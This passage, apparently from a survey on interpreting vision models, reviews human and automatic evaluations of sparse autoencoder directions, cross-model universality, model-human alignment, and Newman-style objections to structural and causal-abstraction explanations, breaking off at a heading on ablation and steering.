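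In the describing task, other participants wrote a short description of what the direction responds to and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored each description for plausibility, using CLIP to measure how well the text fits the parts of the nine photographs where the direction responds most. Descriptions paired with the wrong direction score about 0.19. The researchers also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction are. The results come from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

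| Model | Training | Localizability (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

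All six models score well above the reference values for both tasks, so people can make some sense of the typical direction in each. But every foundation model scores below ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size, on all three measures. Confidence is a poor guide, since people were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on localizability and agreement.

In the pointing task, a participant who ignored the examples and clicked on the main object would probably still do fairly well, because the directions were important for the label. This shortcut doesn't help anyone write a description, however, and the two tasks rank the models in much the same way. The directions themselves are also in some doubt. When Colin and colleagues retrained each SAE from a different random start, only about half the directions for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close counterpart in the second version. But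 when they restricted the analysis to the stable directions, no model's localizability changed by more than about three points, and both label-trained models stayed ahead.

### What goes with being easy to interpret

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that predict a model's scores. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not correlate significantly with interpretability. Neither did accuracy at dividing a picture into labelled regions or at telling which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to count as significant, and the one between plausibility and dividing pictures into regions was −0.77. The results show that better models were not automatically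 easier to interpret, at least among these six, but they don't rule out a real conflict between capability and interpretability.

The best predictor was locality, which is how far a direction's response is confined to a small part of the picture. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A response spread evenly over the picture gives 0, and a response at a single pixel gives 1. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It makes sense that a direction that responds to one spot is easier to identify, because a diffuse response leaves people to guess what a large area has in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local responses, did much better at the pointing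 task than DINOv2.

Zimmermann and colleagues had tested almost the same idea on their own data and found no reliable relation between how localised a unit's response is and how well people understand it. They compared single units from many layers, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models at the final layer. Locality could therefore help distinguish models that people understand better from those they understand less well, without explaining why one unit is clearer than another. Locality may also be correlated with some other difference in training, and only an experiment that changed locality alone could separate their effects.

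The other predictor is how well a model's broad similarity judgements match human ones, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. People better understood the directions in models that matched more closely. This relationship was significant on one of the two data sets that test broad similarity, with correlations of about 0.85. Matching human judgements of fine detail made no clear difference, and neither did attending to the same regions of a picture as people do. Colin and colleagues tested more than two dozen correlations on only six models, so the result for broad similarity needs repeating. The result for attention suggests that a model can attend to the same regions as people and still represent them in ways that people can't understand.

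### Automatic scores for sparse autoencoders

Studies like these are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A single SAE can have more than 7,000 directions, so researchers usually rely on automatic scores. These scores would be adequate substitutes if they agreed with one another and with people.

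Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven such scores across their 27 SAEs, including their language-model test, sparsity, reconstruction accuracy and the similarity of the images that activate a direction most strongly. Only three pairs of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the wrong sign. For example, sparser SAEs tended to have less distinct directions, the reverse of what the linear representation hypothesis requires. Much of this pattern comes from a difference between the simplest design and the other two, so it is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity within a single design.

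None of these three pairs included the language-model test. The human evidence for it comes from only 16 people and two directions. Over 14 pictures, the correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The model also outscored the average participant on both directions. It could therefore score highly by finding a pattern in captions that people would not find in the pictures.

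Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from concepts that people have already marked in photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One collection is labelled with the colours, shapes and patterns of birds, and the other with the objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, they look for sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions that activate on the same photographs. They score each match with F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of photographs activating the direction that show the concept, and R is the share of photographs showing the concept that activate the direction.

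Suppose 80 photographs show a striped belly. One direction switches on for 50 photographs, 40 of which show a striped belly, so P = 0.8, R = 0.5 and F₁ is about 0.62. A second direction switches on for 30 of the remaining striped bellies and nothing else. Together the two directions cover 80 photographs, 70 of which show a striped belly, so F₁ rises to 0.875. SAEs often split one concept across directions like this, and a method that allowed only one direction per concept would underrate them. Klotz and colleagues therefore let up to three directions share a concept, which gave consistently better matches.

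They also checked whether each score differs between a trained SAE and one with random weights. Their matching score did, but the score for how similar a direction's strongest images are, which Chiaburu and colleagues also used, barely changed. Another common measure was higher for the untrained SAE. If an untrained SAE can score as well as a trained one, a high score isn't evidence that training has found anything. This control randomises only the SAE and leaves the vision model intact, so it doesn't show how much of a match depends on what the vision model itself learned.

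A direction that matches a concept across photographs could still be responding to something that often appears with it, as tarmac does with cars. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped, and checked the results by hand. After this edit, the directions matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score is the average change for the added concept minus the average change for the removed one. If the "striped" directions switch on in 30% of pairs, the "solid" ones switch off in 20%, and none change in the opposite way, the score is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. This test is close to the experiment Räz asked for.

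Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. With one common design trained on the bird photographs, the matches kept improving up to 2,048 directions, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Even the directions that best matched bird attributes did much worse than a linear probe on the same activations, so the vision models carry information about these concepts that SAEs don't recover as separate directions. The test covers only concepts on the list, so it would miss a direction that responds to something recognisable but unlisted.

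### What models have in common

Olah and colleagues claimed that different networks form similar features and circuits, but called their evidence anecdotal. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) have since compared 162 models systematically in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. The models include convolutional networks and transformers, and their training ranged from labels and captions to tasks such as removing noise.

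Units in different models have no natural counterparts, so the comparison uses similarities between pictures. Mahner and colleagues gave each model the same 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. If zᵢ is the activation near the end of the model for photograph i, the similarity between photographs i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the activations move apart. They then approximated the whole table S by a product WWᵀ, in which W has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is what they call a dimension. It gives every photograph a weight, so one dimension might have high weights for animals and another for shiny surfaces. A dimension is thus a way of grouping pictures, and it need not correspond to any one direction in the activations.

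To measure how widely models share a dimension, the researchers paired it with one dimension from each of the other models, choosing the pairs to give the best overall match. Its universality score is the average squared cosine between the weights in these pairs, corrected for chance overlap. A dimension that was exactly the same in every model would score 1. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and ones that few other models had.

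People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. They said that 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by a kind of object or other concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance. This is better evidence for recognisable content than the curve detectors, because it covers many models and the late layers where objects matter. It supports only part of Olah and colleagues' claim, though, because two models can both group animals together but compute that grouping with different circuits.

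Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were, and that convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly. Networks trained on a single narrow task, such as removing noise from pictures, shared little with the rest, and untrained networks shared almost nothing. The researchers tested models that do tasks people find useful, and they used photographs of everyday objects. Both choices make categories such as "animal" and "food" more likely to appear, so we can't infer that every successful vision model must develop them.

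The study also bears on whether human vision relies on the same groupings, though its neural evidence comes from macaques. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which is central to recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74 across models). They also better predicted which of three objects people pick as the odd one out (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions did better than the other half on both tests.

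The more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is real, but both halves miss most of what determines people's choices. The predictions of brain activity are also limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers fitted a separate set of weights to link each model's dimensions to the recordings. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the monkey's brain groups objects by those dimensions. Stronger evidence comes from nine models that earlier researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgements. In eight of them, the dimensions became more universal and predicted neural activity and human choices better.

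### More accurate models and human vision

Some of the evidence that models' features diverge from human ones comes from how well models predict neural responses. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted responses in monkey visual cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this relation has reversed. On one public benchmark, predictions improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in the neural responses. Beyond that, the best predictions got worse as accuracy rose. A second set of recordings showed the same reversal across hundreds of models. EVA-02, a 2023 model that recognises objects more accurately than people, predicted neural responses no better than a small network from 2019.

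Their third comparison concerns the evidence models use. In an online game, people taught a virtual student to recognise objects by marking the parts of a photograph that identify the object. For the models, Linsley and colleagues calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the decision. The human and model maps were most alike for a network trained to resist adversarial changes, and they became steadily less alike among more accurate models. Some vision transformers depended on backgrounds and watermarks. Human vision doesn't rely on these features, but they are recognisable, so a participant in Colin and colleagues' study might have identified them easily.

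Both kinds of map are indirect. People marked what they thought was important and could be wrong about their own vision, although the marked regions did help other people recognise the objects. Pixel sensitivity shows how tiny changes would affect a model's decision, which may differ from what the model relies on in the unaltered picture. The maps also show only where the evidence is, so they could look the same for a person who recognises a dog by the shape of its head and a model that uses the fur there.

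The decline doesn't seem to be inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks both to classify photographs and to match the human maps, the networks predicted neural activity better, and adversarial changes fooled them in a more human-like way. The researchers attribute the decline to highly accurate models having discovered strategies that biological vision doesn't use. But no single design choice they examined accounted for the differences in alignment among the more accurate models, so the cause of the decline remains unknown.

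### Texture and shape

The best-known claim that networks and people use different features concerns texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard convolutional networks mostly answered "elephant". This result is one reason many researchers came to believe that networks, unlike people, rely on texture rather than shape.

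Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that images with conflicting shape and texture show which cue determines a network's answer, not how much the network depends on either in ordinary photographs. They weakened shape, texture and colour separately and compared how much recognition suffered in people and networks. By this measure, convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the edges and outlines of small parts, and newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence. The two studies' measurements are compatible, since a cue can determine the answer in a conflict without being the one a network usually needs. But the later study removes much of the support for the general claim that networks recognise objects by texture. Networks may instead differ from people in how much they depend on small pieces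 of shape rather than the whole outline.

Silhouettes from the original texture study offer another check because they have no texture or interior detail. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 80 of them to 45 models, and 34 models identified the objects more accurately than the ten people in the original study. Current models can clearly use shape when they have nothing else. For 15 of the models, though, the researchers first worked out which activations each category's silhouettes produced, so the models' success doesn't show that they rely on outlines in photographs.

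### Comparing mistakes

If two observers use the same features, the same pictures should confuse them. Athreya and Malladi measure this by error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the model and the people are both right or both wrong about a picture, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the silhouettes and people are right about 80%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they agree on 80% of the pictures, κ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. This is compared with the κ between one person and another.

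Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people reached this standard, and all four are commercial models whose internal workings are not public. CLIP, which was about as accurate as people, came close, while SigLIP was more accurate but made rather different mistakes. High accuracy can therefore occur with human-like errors but doesn't guarantee them.

The silhouette task was one of four about Gestalt grouping, people's tendency to see separate marks or incomplete shapes as wholes. The others were picking the odd colour out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting groups of coloured points. Models that resembled people on one task often did not on another. Among the 15 encoders, DINOv2 was closest to people on colours and CLIP on objects. Anyone who claims that a model "groups like a human" therefore has to specify the task.

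The difficulty of the pictures affects how alike two observers' errors seem, because errors are rare on clear pictures and mostly guesses on pictures that nobody can recognise. To address this, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used photographs with many kinds of distortion and ranked each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy. They found that people's mistakes depended more on how hard a distortion made a picture to recognise than on the kind of distortion.

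At moderate difficulty, people agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than any model agreed with people. But when a model and a person both got a picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong label about as often as another person would. These models may have learned similarities between categories like those people see, even though different pictures are hard for them. Xu and colleagues report that models trained on images and text were the most consistently human-like overall. Only four people saw each distortion condition, so the human standard is uncertain.

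A model's mistakes are indirect evidence about the features it uses. Different features can lead to the same errors, and two people who rely on the same features may still disagree about a blurred photograph. If a model consistently makes different mistakes from people under the same conditions, it is probably doing something different, but we can't tell from the mistakes which internal states are responsible.

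### How models can share dimensions and still diverge

The 162 models can converge on human-like groupings even as the most accurate models move away from human vision, partly because the shared dimensions are only part of what a model represents. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones accounted for the model's similarities. Widely shared dimensions were no more important than those specific to a few models. A model can therefore have the same "animal" dimension as the others while much of its behaviour depends on dimensions that people can't interpret.

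The studies also measure different things. The shared dimensions show which objects a model treats as alike, whereas the maps of Linsley and colleagues show which pixels influence a decision. A model that recognises dogs partly by watermarks will still group dogs together as people do, despite using different evidence, as long as the watermarks are a reliable cue in its photographs. This would also explain why some models confuse the same categories as people do but have trouble with different pictures.

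The number of dimensions also makes a difference. Mahner and colleagues summarised each model in 50 dimensions, while Colin and colleagues trained SAEs with thousands of directions. Broad groupings such as animals or food are easy to recognise, but they leave out most of what distinguishes one photograph of a dog from another. The directions that matter for a particular label may encode this finer detail, where models have less in common with one another and perhaps with people.

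The shared dimensions make it reasonable to expect that the model groups cars with other vehicles, but they give much less reason to think that it identified this car by its wheels. To test this, a researcher could make pairs of photographs like those of Klotz and colleagues, changing only the wheels, and see whether people and the model lose confidence to the same degree.

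## Whether structural correspondence comes too cheaply

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, replying to Bertrand Russell, raised an objection that threatens any explanation based on matching relations. Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or the relations are. Newman pointed out that anyone can find any structure in any collection of things, as long as it has enough members. If so, we learn almost nothing from being told that the world has a certain structure, beyond how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

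### Three states and three objects

In the street example, the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 stand for a bollard at 2 metres, a bicycle at 4 metres and a car at 8 metres. Suppose a researcher scrambles the assignment, pairing 0.1 with the car, 0.2 with the bollard and 0.4 with the bicycle. "Is smaller than" no longer matches "is nearer than", because the smallest value now goes with the farthest object. But the researcher can invent a relation, "blicks", that holds only from the car to the bollard, from the car to the bicycle and from the bollard to the bicycle. One value is then smaller than another exactly when the first object blicks the second, so the scrambled assignment meets the formal definition of a structural correspondence.

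The researcher can also keep "is nearer than" and instead invent a relation among the states, one that holds from 0.2 to 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.1 and from 0.4 to 0.1. This version is more worrying for interpretability because the claim about the scene sounds ordinary and the invented relation is hidden in the description of the network.

Allowing only natural relations doesn't solve the problem when there are three objects. A car is heavier than an iron bollard, which is heavier than a bicycle, so the scrambled assignment still matches an ordinary relation. Choosing both relations in advance and using more objects helps more. A random assignment puts three objects in the right order of distance one time in six, but ten objects only one time in 3,628,800. A match is therefore weaker evidence the more freedom the researcher had in finding it.

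### When any network matches any algorithm

Causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm, gives researchers a similar freedom. One algorithm for deciding whether the bicycle and the car are more than 3 metres apart works out each object's distance, subtracts one from the other and compares the result with 3. To test whether a network follows it, a researcher shows the network the street photograph, replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from a second photograph, and runs the later layers. If that part holds the bicycle's distance, and the bicycle in the second photograph is 9 metres away, the network should now place it 1 metre from the car and change its answer from yes to no.

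It is hard to know which part to replace, because the distance may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore pass the activation h through an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, swap some of the numbers in φ(h), and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They usually train φ so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

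Most researchers use a linear φ, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for its task. The proof covers swaps that use values arising from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
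- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own unit, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption means that the network and the algorithm already give the same output for every ordinary input. The theorem removes the distinction between algorithms that reach the same answers by different steps, and explaining how the network works requires that distinction.

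The proof works because each activation identifies its input uniquely. A complicated enough map can compute the value of a step of the algorithm from the activation, put that value in one number and keep everything else in the spare ones. After a swap, the map can convert the numbers back into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the map itself does the algorithm's computation. The second assumption is less likely to hold for some vision models than for the language models Sutter and colleagues discuss, since a convolutional network that sets low values to zero and pools its units may give two slightly different photographs the same activation.

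The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. For their first task, they trained a small three-layer network to decide, almost perfectly, whether two pairs of short vectors are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the network's agreement with an algorithm that compares each pair separately dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished with those comparisons by then. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% agreement on a network with random weights. But no map got much beyond 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer, probably because even the nonlinear maps were too small.

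The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, "Juana". The two smallest models never learn to do this. Yet a nonlinear map aligned models of every size with an algorithm for the task, and the agreement was 100% before any training. This happened even though the networks don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

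Agreement was low, however, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, which is a good reason to test any proposed correspondence on material unlike that used to find it.

### The same output from differently arranged states

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between states instead of training a map, which seems to leave less room for contrived correspondences. But those distances can change without any change in what the network does.

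Suppose a layer has two units, and three photographs produce the activations A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). The next layer adds three times the first number to the second, giving outputs of 0, 3 and 2. If we multiply the first unit's values by 10 and reduce its weight in the next layer from 3 to 0.3, the outputs stay the same, but A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. Unlike this stretch, the rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to a layer preserved all distances.

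Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in linear networks with two layers. Such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output as it was:

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

They describe all the weights that solve a task equally well, and find that many of these solutions allow almost any table of similarities between hidden activations. In one case, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed items correctly in a hierarchy. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden activations can produce different outputs if their later weights differ.

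Similarly, Braun and colleagues altered a nonlinear network for recognising handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training set stayed the same.

Some solutions are more constrained. If the weights keep both the hidden activations and the later weights as small as possible overall, the training data fix the similarity table completely. Braun and colleagues asked what might lead a network to such a solution, and found that resistance to noise in the input does not. Its expected effect on the error is proportional to

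‖W₂W₁‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of the product. Any Q cancels out of this product, so the hidden states can still take many forms. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain them either.

Noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, its effect depends on

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds all the inputs. The two terms measure the size of the hidden activations and of the later weights, so Q no longer cancels. In the small example, an error of 0.01 in the weight that reads the first unit changes the output for B by 0.01 before the stretch and by 0.1 after it. A network that has to withstand such errors therefore can't arrange its states arbitrarily. The digit networks behaved similarly, though copying units made a network more robust than other changes did, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

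These results show what is possible, but trained vision models may vary much less than the results allow. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights, which are among the more constrained ones. Mahner and colleagues also found the same dimensions in many of their 162 models, which would be surprising if the similarities were arbitrary. Still, a researcher can't determine from a similarity table alone whether training has constrained the similarities in a given model.

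The stretched layer also shows how the structural view avoids the problem. Stretching changed the distance between B and C, but the difference between them that the next layer uses was 1 before and after. A researcher who looks for a match in all the distances may be studying relations that don't affect the output, even though the relation that does affect it is preserved.

### What similarity between states does imply

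Similarity measures do carry some information about function. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, relate several of them to linear readouts like the probes described earlier. Suppose each photograph has a target number z, which might be the distance to the nearest car. For two networks X and Y, take the best linear readout of z from each, subject to a penalty on large weights, and call the lists of predictions ẑ_X and ẑ_Y. Averaged over many possible targets, their agreement is

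E[ẑ_X · ẑ_Y] / √(E[ẑ_X · ẑ_X] · E[ẑ_Y · ẑ_Y]).

Harvey and colleagues show that this equals centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares two similarity tables. A high CKA score therefore means that both networks support similar readouts for the average target. Changing the penalty gives other popular measures.

The average covers arbitrary targets, including ones that correspond to nothing useful about a photograph. Two networks could agree on most of these targets but disagree about depth. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead choose a fixed set of targets. For the layout explanation, these would be the measured distances in the street.

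They also studied Procrustes distance, which is how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. If this distance is small, the average difference between readouts must be small too. But when the two networks' similarity tables differ slightly in many dimensions at once, the distance can be large even though nearly the same information can be decoded from both networks.

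Any such comparison depends on which transformations it ignores. The original and stretched layers count as identical if researchers allow every linear map, but not if they allow only rotations. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), Almudévar and Ortega measure similarity as the share of variation in one set of activations that a permitted map can predict from the other. They compute this in both directions and keep the lower value. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, the score never fell when they allowed a wider family of maps.

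Almudévar and Ortega also conclude that if two representations are similar enough, they are similar in function. The apparent conflict with Braun and colleagues arises because the two studies mean different things by function. Almudévar and Ortega ask whether a suitable map would let one network's later layers perform as well on the other's activations. Braun and colleagues ask what each network computes with the later weights it has. Similar representations guarantee that similar information is available to later layers, but those layers can use it differently or ignore it.

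Almudévar and Ortega found that the reverse inference fails even under their own definition. Networks often supported the same labels with quite different activations, because a label requires only part of the information in a photograph. They also found that, on one collection with 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones, networks were almost always at least as interchangeable for the broad classes as for the narrow ones. Two models that both recognise vehicles may therefore share little of the information needed to locate them.

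The philosopher Bojana Grujičić similarly argues that when researchers compare convolutional networks with the brain, representational similarity analysis underdetermines explanations of how the brain recognises objects. Different similarity measures match different aspects of the two systems, and the analysis gives no reason to think that one aspect matters more for recognition than another. The same holds when a researcher compares a table of a vision model's states with the distances in a street.

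### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to limit contrived correspondences is to allow only linear maps. These gave more sensible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, whereas a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

But a linear map can also learn too much. It sometimes scored higher than the model it was supposed to describe. If a layer has 768 units and the researcher has only 500 photographs, a linear probe can usually fit any 500 numbers exactly, even made-up distances, so only its predictions for new photographs count as evidence.

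Linear maps can also miss relations that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A vision model could plausibly also use a circle to represent the direction an object faces, because 359 degrees is close to 1 degree. A single linear scale would put these two directions at opposite ends.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that a network encodes the property linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do so. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting maps to linear ones usefully limits what a researcher can invent, but it doesn't show that the network encodes the property linearly.

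### Control tasks and random baselines

Control tasks check how much a probe can learn on its own. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019 for language models. They gave each word a random label, trained a probe to predict these labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy of a similar probe on the real task. They called the difference selectivity. A probe that does equally well on both tasks may have memorised which answer goes with which word.

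To test a depth probe, a researcher could assign every kind of object a made-up distance, such as 7 metres for all bollards and 3 metres for all bicycles. If the probe learned these as accurately as the measured distances, its success with the measured ones might come from identifying the kind of object and matching it to a typical distance. If it learned the measured distances much more accurately, that would count against this explanation, though the probe could still be relying on an object's height in the picture.

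A second check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Even before training, a convolutional network's activations vary with where things are in the picture, so a probe may recover how high something is in the picture even if the network has learned no layout. If the trained network does no better, training has not improved the correspondence. The trained network could still exploit it, since training could have taught later layers to use a correspondence that was already there.

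In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. Their main tests left two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, intact and held part of each SAE at or near random values. In one baseline the directions stayed random, and in another the encoder weights that determine when each direction switches on stayed random. In a third, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random start.

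The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a given concept with a single direction, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model's output while preserving others. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't establish that an SAE found directions the model uses.

However, most of the closest matches came from the third baseline, which was less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's layer, which has 2,304 units, would almost never be that closely aligned, so the baseline's directions could have learned a good deal. With completely random directions, one SAE design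 accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% when fully trained. Another design scored about 0.6 on changing facts, compared with about 0.73. Random directions did almost as well as trained ones at finding a given concept, which makes that test the least informative of the four.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions occurred much more often than others, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions, although real activations may not be sums of independent directions.

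### Whether exploitation answers Newman

Exploitation limits the choice of relations differently. It requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relation and that the match with the scene explain success. Suppose the activations followed the scrambled assignment, with 0.2 for the bollard, 0.4 for the bicycle and 0.1 for the car. The layer that checks whether two values differ by more than 0.15 would get two of the three pairs wrong. The match between "is smaller than" and "blicks" would still be perfect, but it would explain none of the layer's success.

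This also rules out the random Pythia models. They can't do the name task, so they have no success for a correspondence to explain, however well a map aligns them with an algorithm. A trained model is a harder case because it does succeed, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to it too. Their result also shows that an intervention isn't automatically evidence of causal sensitivity. If researchers train a map to produce the outputs their algorithm predicts, then report that swaps produce those outputs, the map may have introduced the relation they claim to have found.

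For the layout explanation, the researcher can avoid this by fitting the map to measured distances alone, without looking at the model's outputs, and only then using it to change the activations and predict how the outputs will change. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a map to predict the outputs correctly, since the maps in its proof depend on detailed knowledge of how the later layers respond. If the predictions hold for new streets and new kinds of object, a contrived correspondence becomes an unlikely explanation. But the method will miss a layout that the model encodes in a form the chosen family of maps can't express.

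### Whether recognisable features come as cheaply

The view that explanations need recognisable features also faces a version of Newman's objection, because somebody can always define a concept, such as "wheel or round café table", to fit whatever makes a unit fire. People's existing vocabulary normally prevents this, since it included "wheel" before anyone looked at the unit.

Even with a fixed vocabulary, researchers can still choose among units and directions. If a random direction had one chance in 10,000 of matching "wheel" well enough to pass a test, about seven of the 73,728 directions in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma would pass by luck. Kim and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing their concept directions with directions from random sets of pictures. The edited photographs of Klotz and colleagues address another part, because a direction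 that matches a concept by luck in one collection of pictures is unlikely to respond correctly when only a bird's belly changes.

Neither view is always easier to satisfy by chance. A direction that switches on for half of a set of photographs can sort ten of them into "on" and "off" in 1,024 ways, while ten objects can be ordered by distance in 3,628,800 ways. A detailed structural match chosen in advance can therefore be harder to get by chance than a match with a single word. But a structural match found by searching through many relations and maps may be much weaker evidence.

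The third view, that the states behind an output may be neither, depends on the same choices. If any map counts, a researcher can find some correspondence in almost any network, so a claim that there is none will nearly always be false. If only single units and familiar words count, that claim is easy to make but shows little. Someone who argues that a model got a distance right without representing the layout therefore has to say which maps they tried, just as someone who claims to have found the layout does.

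## Whether a state guides the output as the explanation says

A probe may pick out information that the later layers never use, even if it predicts the distance to a car in new photographs and does much worse on made-up distances. Suppose a layer has two units, and a street photograph produces the activation a = (3, 1). A trained probe with the direction v = (1, 0) returns 3, the distance to the car in metres. The next layer computes a single output as a weighted sum of the two units.

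If the weights are (0, 1), the output is 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1. To test whether the distance affects the output, the researcher sets the activation to zero along v. This leaves (0, 1), and the output is still 1. If the weights are (0.5, 1), the same change lowers the output from 2.5 to 1. The activation and the probe are the same in both cases, so the researcher could not have found this difference by examining the probe.

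More generally, if v has length 1, removing it from an activation leaves a − (v·a)v, and an output computed with weights w falls by

(v·a)(w·v).

The probe measures the first factor, but the second depends on the later layer. Real networks have many later layers, most of them nonlinear, so researchers can rarely work out the effect from the weights. They have to change the activation, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs.

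### Ablation, steering and swapping

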